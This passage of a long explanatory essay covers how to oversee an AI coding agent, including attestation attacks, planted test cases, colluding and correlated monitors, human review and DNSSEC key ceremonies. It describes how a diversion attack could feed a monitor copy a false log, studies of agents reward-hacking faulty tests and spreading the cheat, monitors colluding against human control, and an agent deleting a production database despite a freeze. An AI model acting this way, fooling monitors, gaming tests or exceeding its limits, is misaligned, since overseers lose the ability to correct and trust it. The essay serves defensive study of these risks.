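An attacker can also misuse a valid attestation report without tampering with the chip. A program connecting to a protected machine usually needs both an encrypted connection and an attestation report, and must verify that they come from the same machine. In a relay attack, a malicious machine obtains a report from a genuine one and presents it as its own, so the program encrypts its data for the wrong recipient. In a diversion attack, the attacker redirects the connection from the intended machine to another running the same approved software.

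*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) warned of the relay problem and proposed tying the report to the connection. But in July 2026 a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden reported testing seven ways of doing this, and none prevented relays. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* says the weakness affects real products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

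How much an attacker needs for a relay depends on the design. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that some designs allow relays once an attacker obtains credentials that the genuine machine uses for many connections. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under the paper's assumptions, stealing such credentials from a well-built design requires a physical attack. If so, relays are mostly a further consequence of physical attacks like TEE.fail.

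These faults are in the protocol, so software changes can fix at least part of the problem. One proposal ties each report to the current connection, so it is useless for any other. That does not help with diversion, where the report is true and the machine really runs the approved software. *TEE Anchor* proposes that the organisation holding the machines vouch for each one.

Diversion could defeat the company's interlock. An attacker starts a second copy of the approved monitor on another machine and feeds it a false log that shows only harmless activity. The copy has the right measurement and a genuine report, so the gate accepts the permits it signs while the agent does damage. The gate can prevent this by accepting permits from only one particular machine. Alternatively, each permit could include a hash of the log entries the monitor has read, which the gate would check against its own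 copy of the log.

### The makers' reply

Intel and AMD do not regard the physical attacks as failures of their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said much the same about two earlier attacks that used similar devices. Its memory encryption offers limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against tampering or the replay of old data, as Intel stated in 2021. Intel advises anyone who relies on a machine to find out how well its owner protects it physically. Both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, the lists of attackers that a product is meant to resist.

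The reply is consistent with what the makers had published, and it is mostly good enough for the company in the running example. The company's main worry is its own coding agent, which cannot physically install a circuit board in a server, though it might persuade or pay someone to do it. An attack like Fabricked is a bigger concern, because an agent that gained full control of a server might carry it out alone.

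The reply is much less satisfactory when the machine's owner is the one under suspicion. Suppose a regulator wants proof that an AI developer keeps its monitors switched on, and the developer runs them in its own data centre. The developer has unlimited access to the machines, plenty of time, and can easily afford the $159. An attestation report would then convince the regulator only if it already trusted the developer not to tamper with the hardware. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain networks in the same position. These networks let anyone join with a machine kept anywhere, as long as it presents a valid report, and they use TEEs so that nobody has to trust the machine's operator.

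Proof-of-guardrail avoids the worst of this because the developer rents the machine from Amazon, which keeps possession of it. The user has to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing key. This is an improvement over trusting the developer alone, because the developer and Amazon would probably have to cooperate to deceive the user.

Even an honest owner cannot fully rule out physical attacks. De Meulemeester and colleagues list attacks by technicians and contractors with access to the racks, tampering with servers in transit, and governments legally compelling access.

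### What the hardware anchor rests on

Sokolov concludes that attestation changes what must be trusted but does not remove the need for trust. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 make it fairly clear what must now be trusted.

Hardware attestation depends first on the manufacturer's keys. A key taken from one Intel machine could sign reports about any program, so a verifier that accepts every genuine Intel processor is only as secure as the least protected one. Suppose each machine has a one in 100,000 chance per year of losing its key, independently of the others. The chance that at least one key leaks within a year is about 9.5% if the gate accepts reports from any of 10,000 machines, but 0.002% if it accepts only the company's own two. Chuang and colleagues report that several operators are adopting lists of accepted machines, or checking that a machine is in a secure data centre. A list takes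 almost no work for a company that knows which machines it owns.

The firmware comes next, because it decides what the chip measures and signs. It is software, so it has bugs and gets updated, and the customer usually cannot inspect it. Schlüter and colleagues found the flaw in AMD's design partly because AMD publishes some of its code. They had to give up analysing Intel's equivalent because it is proprietary and undocumented, so the lack of a matching attack on Intel is weak evidence that Intel's is safer. Running the gate and the monitor on chips from different makers would have helped against Fabricked, which affects only AMD. It would help less against an attacker who attaches a device to the memory, since TEE.fail worked on both makers' processors.

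The chain ends with whoever has physical control of the machine, which no measurement covers. An attestation report can show that a server runs the approved monitor on current firmware, but not who has a key to the room. The company needs people and procedures to control that access, just as it needs someone to read the theorem when it proves software correct.

The company also has to update the list of expected measurements with each new version of the monitor, since each version has a new hash. Anyone who can edit the list can make the gate accept a different monitor, even when the chip is genuine, its firmware is current and the signature is valid.

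## Monitors that check one another

The company could have one monitor watch the list of measurements that its gate accepts, and add a second monitor so that the two watch each other. The chain would then have no last, unguarded monitor, as in Hurwicz's ring of guards.

An intruder who controls every monitor in the ring can make each one report that the others are healthy. The checks are circular unless at least one depends on something the monitors do not control, such as a harmful case that someone planted in secret or a copy of the records that an outsider holds.

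### Guards with a reason to look

A ring of guards who are all honest may not stay honest by itself. Hurwicz denies that a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, enforces itself. The usual argument that it does covers only moves that the rules allow, but a guard who can take a bribe has another move. A law-abiding player may also see no advantage in staying law-abiding once everyone else is breaking the rules. A ring of guards could therefore settle into honesty or into corruption.

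Hurwicz gives an example of the second outcome. Members of an agency took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs, so the guards at each level profited from the crime they were supposed to prevent. Higher judicial officials ended the scheme with a sting operation. Hurwicz thinks they probably acted out of self-interest, since the arrests advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

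Everyone could see the officials' success, but a guard whose work nobody sees is harder to motivate. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) uses the example of Ann, who owns a restaurant and hires Bob to compare the till with the bills each night. If Ann pays Bob a bonus for reporting a shortfall, he can report one without counting. A bonus for reporting that the till balances has the same problem, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count either.

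To solve this, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a shortfall, and on other nights only if he reports that the till balances. Bob has to count the money to know which report will earn his pay.

Suppose that counting costs Bob 1 in effort and that Ann takes money on 2% of nights. Compared with always reporting that the till balances, counting earns Bob the reward for a planted shortfall on 2% of nights. This covers his effort only if

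0.02 × reward > 1,

so the reward must exceed 50. Counting also has to pay better than always reporting a shortfall. For that, the payment for a correct all-clear must exceed 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The table shows what Bob can expect per night if Ann pays 60 and 1.20.

| What Bob does | Expected pay | Cost of effort | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and reports the truth | 2.38 | 1 | 1.38 |
| Always reports that the till balances | 1.18 | 0 | 1.18 |
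| Always reports a shortfall | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

Bob cannot tell a theft by someone else from one of Ann's tests, so with these payments he does best to report both. If Ann plants shortfalls less often, she has to raise the reward in proportion. At one night in 1,000, it must exceed 1,000, which may be more than she can pay at once.

Rahman also explains why Ann does not need a second Bob to watch the first. If Bob's way of cutting corners could ever change his reports, Ann can use payments like these to make the shortcut unprofitable. If it could never change them, whatever happened to the till, his reports reveal every shortfall that careful counting would, and Ann has no reason to stop him. The arrangement still relies on Ann, because the model assumes that she keeps her side of the contract and that there is proof of which nights she took money.

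Many organisations use planted tests. Rahman's examples include US airport security, which superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' screens, and police departments that left wallets containing marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in.

### Planted cases for an AI monitor

The company can use planted cases to measure how often its monitor misses. If a monitor misses 1% of such cases, its chance of catching 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If the monitor catches all 300, the company can therefore be 95% confident that it misses less than about 1% of cases like those planted. A single miss would raise that limit to about 1.6%. At one planted case a day, the test takes ten months, and the company has to repeat it whenever it replaces the monitor.

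A monitor that flagged everything would also pass the test. Rahman's contract addresses this problem by paying for correct all-clears, and the company can address it by including harmless runs in the test and counting false alarms.

Planted cases can also show whether a monitor is intact, because each case tests every step from the log to the engineer's phone. In the OpenAI incident where the monitor kept recording findings but no human received an alert, a planted case would have revealed the fault as soon as someone noticed that its alert was missing. A planted case would not have exposed the hijacked Trivy scanner, because the scanner's results stayed correct.

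The list of planted cases has to stay secret from the monitor. In a ring, each monitor could plant cases for the next, so no single file would contain all the answers. But if one monitor told the next which cases it had planted, both would get perfect scores. Rahman acknowledges the same weakness, since a worker who knows about a test can tell the guard, and no payment scheme in the two-person version can stop the guard from buying the information.

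### When guards can make deals

In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) examines how bribery affects a chain of guards. Each guard can investigate the previous one, at some cost, and report any wrongdoing for a reward. A guard who finds wrongdoing can also offer to keep quiet in return for money.

Suppose a culprit faces a fine of 10 and would pay a guard up to that much for silence. The guard's reward for reporting must then be at least 10, which tempts the guard to accuse people without investigating. If a second guard would expose a false accusation half the time, the fine for making one must be at least 20 to deter it. A guard caught making a false accusation would pay up to 20 for silence, so the second guard's reward must be at least 20. The minimum reward keeps doubling with each added guard and reaches 10,240 for the eleventh.

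Strulovici proves more generally that if investigations sometimes fail and rewards have an upper limit, no arrangement that prevents bribery can also get any guard to investigate truthfully. Closing the chain into a loop, as in Hurwicz's ring, does not obviously help. Strulovici considers the ring vulnerable to collusion, partly because each guard has some indirect control over the guard above.

The proof assumes that guards have no ethics and that neighbours can make deals. The company can address the first assumption by choosing monitors that behave well in tests of collusion, which would make them more like the incorruptible officials Hurwicz calls "intervenors". It can address the second by running the monitors on separate machines with no way to send each other messages. But monitors that cannot communicate cannot watch one another directly, so the company would need a separate program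 to compare their verdicts.

### How many monitors have to agree

A group of monitors can outvote a faulty member, but a faulty monitor might give different answers to different monitors. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem as a story about an army. A commander sends each lieutenant an order to attack or retreat, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the order the commander sent.

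With three generals and one traitor, this is impossible if messages carry no signatures. Consider two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor who orders lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat. Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports the order to retreat.

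Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both situations. Lieutenant 1 must attack in the first, and so must also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must obey the order to retreat in the second. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things.

Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order arrived, and each obeys the majority. If one lieutenant lies about a loyal commander's order, each loyal lieutenant still has two correct orders out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they see the same three orders and reach the same decision. A group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors.

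Signatures that nobody can forge let loyal generals agree however many traitors there are. A lieutenant who receives two different orders signed by the commander knows that the commander is a traitor. But the generals only agree on what the commander ordered, so a group that votes on whether an action is harmful still needs an honest majority.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) applies this theory to monitors that approve an AI agent's actions before they run. The number of monitors needed depends on the kind of check.

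| Kind of check | Monitors needed to tolerate f faults | For one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Each verdict comes with evidence that anyone can check | f + 1 | 2 |
| The answer is a matter of fact, and every monitor sees the same action | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| Monitors may reasonably disagree, or the agent may show them different versions | 3f + 1 | 4 |

The company's gate can send the same logged command to every monitor, so the agent can't show them different versions. The gate then needs only three monitors for a factual question, such as whether a command changes the customer database.

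The distinction may also explain why experiments with language models seem to conflict. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) found that groups of agents solving maths problems could tolerate up to six malicious members out of seven, far beyond the one-third limit. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found that a single faulty agent could disrupt agreement, mostly by preventing the group from reaching any conclusion. Agents can check a maths answer for themselves, so one honest member may be enough. In the second experiment, the agents only had to settle on a number, and there was no right answer to check.

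### Four copies of one model

All these limits are on the number of faulty monitors, so they depend on which monitors can fail separately. Suppose the company runs four copies of one model to tolerate one fault. If a misleading passage in the log fools one copy, it will probably fool the other three, which makes four faults. The company would need 13 monitors to tolerate four faults, but the same passage would fool all 13 if they were copies of the same model. The four copies may therefore count as one party, which can tolerate no faults.

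Lamport and colleagues use the same idea to prove the 3f + 1 limit. They extend the three-general result to larger groups by having each of the three generals act for up to a third of the group. If one of the three is a traitor, everyone that general acts for is a traitor too.

Using different models helps only partly, since their errors overlap. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) therefore treats a simple majority of such monitors as insufficient.

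The evidence that monitors read can matter even more. Zanolini tested 12 small language models, from four families, that had to approve or block payments. Each checked the payment against one of three sources of evidence. Any attack that reliably fooled a monitor into approving a fraud came through one of those sources and affected only monitors that read that source. Zanolini counts three judges that read the same forged invoice as a single monitor.

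Zanolini's remedy is to count sources instead of votes, approving a payment only if the monitors that approve it read at least two sources between them. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule and blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

Attacks that made monitors block good payments, by contrast, could affect monitors from all three sources at once, because they worked through a note from the agent that every monitor read. After one such attack, only one source's monitors still approved good payments, and no rule for the 12 monitors could be both safe and useful. Adding a conventional program that compares payment details, and that text cannot manipulate, solved this problem for the attacks Zanolini measured. For its coding agent, the company might give one monitor the commands, another the resulting file changes and a third the network traffic, and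 show none of them the agent's explanations.

### Logs that outsiders can compare

Monitors can also check one another through a shared record, as long as nobody can rewrite it. Certificate Transparency, for example, provides public logs of the website certificates that authorities issue. Browsers use these certificates to confirm that they have reached the real site, so an attacker who obtains a false one can impersonate a bank. Anyone can search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

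Each log is append-only, meaning its operator can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. The log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes can prove that the log includes a particular entry, and a similarly short proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

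A dishonest log can still keep two histories, showing one to browsers and another to the bank. Both can be append-only and pass every test that a single reader runs. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the IETF standard, warns that a log can evade its auditing methods this way, but an earlier draft by Laurie, one of the system's designers, notes that people can efficiently detect the deception by comparing roots. If the log has signed two different roots for the same number of entries, those signatures prove the deception, just as two conflicting signed orders expose a traitorous commander.

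*CTng* (Kong, 2026) still describes Certificate Transparency as vulnerable to "split-world" attacks, in which a log shows different versions of itself to different readers. Comparing the versions exposes the attack, but only if someone makes the comparison. *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* (transparency.dev, 2025) explains one remedy, in which independent witnesses check that entries have only been added to a log and then countersign its root. A reader who accepts only countersigned roots is protected unless the witnesses cooperate with the log or fail together.

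Witnesses are easy to miscount. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in software that companies could set to require confirmation from several logs. The software counted entries rather than the organisations behind them, so one compromised log could satisfy the rule alone by forging several entries. This is the same problem as with the four copies, although the system has no AI in it.

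The company could keep its agent's actions and its monitors' alerts in a similar log. It could keep the contents private and send only the 32-byte root to two outside organisations every minute, since the root reveals nothing useful about the entries. An intruder who later deleted an alert could not produce a log that matched the old roots. However, the log cannot show that an entry was true when it was written or that every alert reached the log.

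### Cheating that spreads between agents

The 3f + 1 rule assumes a fixed limit on the number of faulty members. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when faults can spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how easily cheating spreads between agents in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents.

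The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and to report it if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test instead of submitting correct code that failed it or reporting the fault. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone.

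Vaid then gave agents a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The other OpenAI models in the study also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and instead reported the faulty test in all 84 trials.

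A monitor can catch cheating without stopping it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could see how to pass the test. Vaid suggests studying whether removing rejected work would help.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, with no labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, no agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

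Suppose the company has four monitors that can read one another's verdicts, one goes wrong, and each of the other three independently has a 44% chance of copying it. There is an 82% chance (1 − 0.56³) that at least one does, which leaves at least two faulty monitors, more than a group of four can tolerate. The 44% comes from agents writing code, and monitors judging logs may copy one another much less. The company can avoid most of the risk by having each monitor commit to a verdict before it sees the others'.

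Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early ones. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record had already marked it as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated after no warning, 12 after one and 2 after two. A monitor's alert should therefore reach the other agents before any automatic check approves the work.

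Agents in a loop cannot be relied on to give such warnings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a swarm of OpenAI agents that shared exploits through a message board, and finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. This may be because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

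### AI guardians that watch each other

Some people would extend mutual checking to the most powerful AI systems. Different organisations would develop several AIs of similar ability, train them separately, and have each one watch the others for dangerous behaviour. Several of them would have to agree to any important action. No AI would have to be perfectly aligned, as long as they did not all fail in the same way, and more capable AIs might be better at detecting one another's deception.

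The idea borrows from the separation of powers in government. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) develops it for AI agents that work for businesses. One branch sets the rules for a task, a second carries it out, and a third checks the result before anyone can use it. The proposal uses the blockchain of the NetX Foundation, where Ruan works. The paper illustrates the design with a scenario rather than an experiment. The design also relies on the kind of protected hardware that researchers broke into in 2025 and 2026.

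One objection is that separately developed AIs may still have the same goals. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more influence and less risk of being switched off, so misaligned monitors could share an interest in weakening human control. They might be able to act on it without communicating, if each could predict what the others would do. Training them separately would do little to prevent this.

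The guardians also need some power to stop one another, and that power can cause harm. Suppose there are five guardians, and each raises a false alarm on 1% of days. If any one of them can halt the system, false alarms will stop it about once every three weeks. If halting takes two guardians, they will do so about once in three years, as long as the guardians' errors are independent. But four misaligned guardians could then prevent a halt, where otherwise it would take all five.

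Nobody has tested an arrangement like this with AIs powerful enough to need it. Anthropic says it has begun to study interactions between agents but is still very uncertain about what they look like at scale. Vaid's results at least suggest that developers should test guardians as a group, since a model that behaves well alone may behave badly after seeing what others do.

When the guardians disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and most proposals give that job to people. A capable guardian might present its case better than the others, or might give people more evidence than they could read. The company has the same problem on a smaller scale whenever two of its monitors disagree about a command and the engineer on duty has a few minutes to choose between them.

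## People and institutions at the top

An engineer who has to choose between two monitors is also a guard, and can be tired, mistaken or dishonest. The other ways of ending the chain also depend on people, because somebody has to read the theorem about the gate, hold the key to the server room and keep the list of planted test cases secret. How far the company can rely on these people depends on what it asks of them. Almost nobody can reliably judge a thousand commands a day, but a small group can approve one important change every three months.

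### Three jobs that stay with people

Ghanem begins with an objection to human oversight. An AI system needs independent checks, but a person doesn't have to provide them. A different kind of model or a proof checker may be more independent of the coding agent than an engineer who has read its output all day. Ghanem accepts most of this but argues that people still have three jobs.

People have to decide what the system ought to do, because no checker can detect an error in the requirement it checks against. Ghanem gives this job to the person or organisation the system is for, arguing that they are entitled to decide even if their judgement is no better than a machine's.

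Under current law and governance standards, a named person or organisation is responsible for an AI system's risks, and a developer cannot pass that responsibility to a model. Ghanem limits this claim to present arrangements, since a country could in principle choose others. Accountability helps before anything goes wrong, because people who expect to justify a decision tend to take more care over it.

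Accountability can also become a way of finding someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who had little control but takes the blame when automation fails. The company's engineer would be in this position if they had a stop button but received 1,000 alerts a day. Ghanem therefore requires the accountable person to have real authority, and enough information, competence and time to use it.

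The last job is to halt the system. An attacker who has corrupted or deceived the underlying models may have defeated every check that runs on them, so the power to stop the agent has to come from outside those models. The trigger can be automatic, as in the company's interlock, where the agent halts when its permit expires. But a person chose the 60-second limit, and someone has to decide when the agent may start again.

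None of these jobs requires anyone to approve individual actions. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live production database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor's chief executive answered for the incident in public, and a snapshot of the platform made it possible to recover the data. The vendor then separated development data from production data, improved its rollback system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

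### Reviewers who defer to the machine

Many companies still ask people to approve actions one at a time, although the research Ghanem collects is discouraging. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices stop properly checking a system they supervise when it is usually reliable, and that training does little to prevent this. In a controlled study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Bainbridge pointed out four decades ago that the more reliable automation becomes, the less practice its operators have when they need to take over.

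Deference to the monitor makes a human layer less independent. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful actions, and an engineer who studies the log without help misses 30%, independently of the monitor. If both examine everything, together they miss 3%. Suppose instead that the engineer sees the monitor's verdict first and half the time accepts it without checking. The engineer then misses 65% of the harmful actions that the monitor missed (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), and together they miss 6.5%.

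The company can reduce this effect by hiding the monitor's verdict until the engineer has recorded their own. Ghanem cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people rely less on a machine when they have to form their own judgement first. People also regain vigilance when the machine's reliability varies, so planted cases could keep the engineers alert as well as test the monitor.

Neither remedy solves the problem of volume. If the agent runs 100,000 commands a day and the monitor flags 1% of them, reviewing the alerts at three minutes each takes 50 hours, or more than six eight-hour shifts. If five of the 1,000 alerts are real, each engineer reads about 160 alerts per shift and usually finds at most one real case. To catch what the monitor missed, the engineers would also have to read the other 99,000 commands, which would take almost 5,000 hours a day at the same pace.

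In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) raises the same concern about the law. Employers and clients usually use incentives, monitoring and enforcement to control the people who act for them. Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Ghanem adds that if an approval step takes minutes in a process that otherwise takes seconds, a company will eventually remove it.

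Ghanem proposes making the human decision earlier. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", a set of actions the agent may take at full speed because the organisation can reverse them soon enough. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and the agent may not take any that cannot wait. The company might let its agent edit files that have a saved history but require approval for changes to the customer database. If this left 20 requests a day, one engineer could spend 15 minutes on each.

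The envelope leaves people with fewer decisions, but each one matters more. Anyone who can widen the envelope can let the agent do almost anything, so the company needs a safe way to widen it.

### The key to the internet's root

Internet engineers have been working on a similar problem since 2010. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into network addresses, and an extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that software can detect forged answers. The operator of .org vouches for the key that signs example.org's records, and the operator of the root, the top level of the system, vouches for .org's key. No one vouches for the root's key, so software that checks signatures has to start with a copy of it. This makes the root's key the trust anchor for the whole system.

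Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) holds this key and uses it only to sign a set of working keys. PTI is an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. Another company, Verisign, signs the root's records with a working key every day. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) sets out the rules, including one that nobody may have a role in controlling both keys.

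PTI uses the root key at a ceremony held four times a year, alternating between Culpeper in Virginia and El Segundo in California. A typical ceremony works like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends the working keys that it wants PTI to sign, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023).
2. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the secure room together. Neither can do it alone.
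3. Two safe controllers open a safe each. As RIPE NCC (2020), Europe's internet address registry, explains, one safe holds the device that contains the root key, and the other holds a set of deposit boxes.
4. At least three of the site's seven crypto officers open their boxes, using metal keys that they have brought with them, and take out the credentials that activate the device.
5. The administrator confirms through a separate channel, such as a phone call, that the request has the same hash as the one Verisign sent. The device then signs the working keys. Neither it nor the computer that runs it is connected to any network.

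A root zone KSK ceremony takes at least seven people in four roles. Verisign staff, outside auditors and occasional guests also attend. The crypto officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community and must not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. *Root Zone KSK ceremony* (Filip, 2023) reports that each site has seven crypto officers, and that another seven volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts the backups. Restoring a backup takes five shares.

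The organisers keep very little secret. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) even gives the PIN for the officers' smart cards, 11223344. (IANA is the function that PTI performs.) The security depends on who has the cards, so a secret PIN would add little, and someone might forget it.

The most recent ceremony was on 12 November 2026 in Culpeper. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) provides the live broadcast, footage from three audit cameras, the script with handwritten notes, and the logs of the computer and the signing device. Anyone can also download the operating system the computer ran and compare its hash. PTI pays an independent accounting firm to audit the operation every year, and the firm's staff may not take part in controlling the key.

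### What corrupt insiders could do

Two corrupt crypto officers cannot activate the device, and the other five can hold the ceremony without them. Three officers are enough, so the ceremony could go ahead if four refused to come, but a fifth refusal would stop it at that site. Decrypting the backups takes more people. Four corrupt shareholders cannot do it, but three who lose or withhold their shares can prevent a recovery.

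Even three corrupt officers would need staff to open the room and the safes. PTI says that the chance of finding a corrupt group large enough is less than one in a million if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. The calculation for an ordinary ceremony might look like this:

| People the plot needs | Chance that enough of them are dishonest |
|---|---|
| Three of the seven crypto officers | 0.38% |
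| One of the two people who can open the first safe | 9.75% |
| One of the two people who can open the second safe | 9.75% |
| The administrator on duty | 5% |
| The witness on duty | 5% |
| All of these together | 0.000009%, or one in 11 million |

Multiplying these figures assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, an assumption that failed for AI judges. The administrator, the witness and the safe controllers normally work for ICANN or PTI, so a corrupt executive or a secret government order might draw all of them into a plot at once. If the chance of that were 1%, the chance of a successful plot would rise to about one in 27,000.

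The staff might not need the officers either. The deposit boxes are in PTI's own building, a person with a drill can open them without the officers' keys, and the PIN is public. But the staff would have to get past cameras and vibration sensors, and explain the broken locks and torn security bags. Much of the officers' value is therefore as witnesses, who make it hard to use the key secretly.

Successful plotters could approve a false working key and use it to forge the signatures on any name in the system, but to deceive anyone they would also have to intercept their victims' lookups. The ceremony protects the trust anchor's integrity. It does not prevent Verisign from misusing a working key that PTI has properly signed, or show that the root's records are right. The correctness of what Verisign signs depends on other checks. PTI also notes that DNSSEC does not identify the legal entity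 behind a name.

### When the officers could not travel

The COVID-19 pandemic made these rules hard to follow in the spring of 2020. PTI had scheduled a ceremony for 23 April, but several of the officers would have had to cross closed borders to attend. Each ceremony provides signatures for the next quarter. Without one, the root's signatures would have run out in July, and software that checks them would have started rejecting names.

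The fallback plan, also on RIPE NCC's site, needed only about six staff. They would use three officers' credentials, opening the boxes with keys the officers had sent or by drilling. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that opening the boxes without the officers present "will shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement.

ICANN went ahead with the ceremony with the fewest possible people. Four officers sent in their keys and staff stood in for them, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). ICANN's policy committee had changed the rules on 6 April so that management could authorise these exceptions, according to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony*. The plan also included signing for extra quarters in advance to reduce the need for another ceremony that year.

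The people at the top of this chain took less than three weeks to rewrite the rules that bound them. The committee's members come from PTI and ICANN. The current rules still let management approve exceptions in a disaster if it documents and announces them. Myasoedov's objection was reasonable, but a rule with no exceptions could have broken a system that much of the internet relies on. PTI announced the exception beforehand and let people watch remotely, which made the exception much harder to abuse.

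### Replacing a trust anchor

PTI has just replaced the root key. The new key, generated in 2024, began signing on 11 October 2026, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. Four days later ICANN said the change had gone as planned, although it was assessing reports that some systems had been affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). The old key is still a valid trust anchor. PTI plans to revoke it on 11 January 2027 and remove it on 22 March.

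The old root zone key signed for eight years, although PTI's rules call for a replacement after five. PTI generated a successor in 2023 but abandoned it. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* describes the latest change as smooth and predictable. Wessels and Arends, who wrote the paper, work for Verisign and ICANN, which carried out the change. IANA now aims to replace the key about every three years, partly to keep software and procedures ready for a change.

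Replacing the key takes so long because people all over the world have copies of it. PTI published the new one in January 2025, and much of the software that checks signatures began accepting it automatically about a month later because it was signed with the old key. This method is safe only while nobody has stolen the old key, since a thief could use it to sign a false successor. PTI has promised to publish an emergency key within 48 hours of a suspected theft. Operators would then have to get that key another way, such as through a software update, and attackers exploited update channels at Trivy and LiteLLM.

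The company could use a smaller version of the ceremony to change its agent's action envelope or the list of monitors its gate accepts. It might require three of five key-holders, including one from outside the company, to meet in person. At LiteLLM, an attacker satisfied a two-person rule with two stolen tokens, which would not have worked if both engineers had needed to be in the room. The company should also practise replacing its keys before it has to in an emergency.

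A ceremony like this suits only rare decisions with a clear right answer. Everyone in the room can see whether two hashes match, but they would be much less useful for judging whether 200 lines of new code contain a backdoor.

### From the auditor to Congress

PTI's auditor needs checking too. In the United States, an official body oversees the auditors of publicly traded companies, and another body oversees that one.

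A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside firm audits them. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget. Congress decides the SEC's funding, the Senate confirms its commissioners, and the courts can overturn its decisions.

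The PCAOB reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The figure fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% for the four largest firms. An auditor can approve accurate accounts on thin evidence, so these rates do not measure how many accounts were wrong. The PCAOB also chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, the figures show that licensed auditors often do the job badly despite detailed standards and legal liability, and that investors would know much less about this without the inspections.

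Audit firms have also cheated the inspectors. KPMG hired former PCAOB employees and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which let the firm improve the paperwork in advance. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million for this and for cheating on internal training exams. A monitor that could identify the cases the company had planted as tests would have the same advantage.

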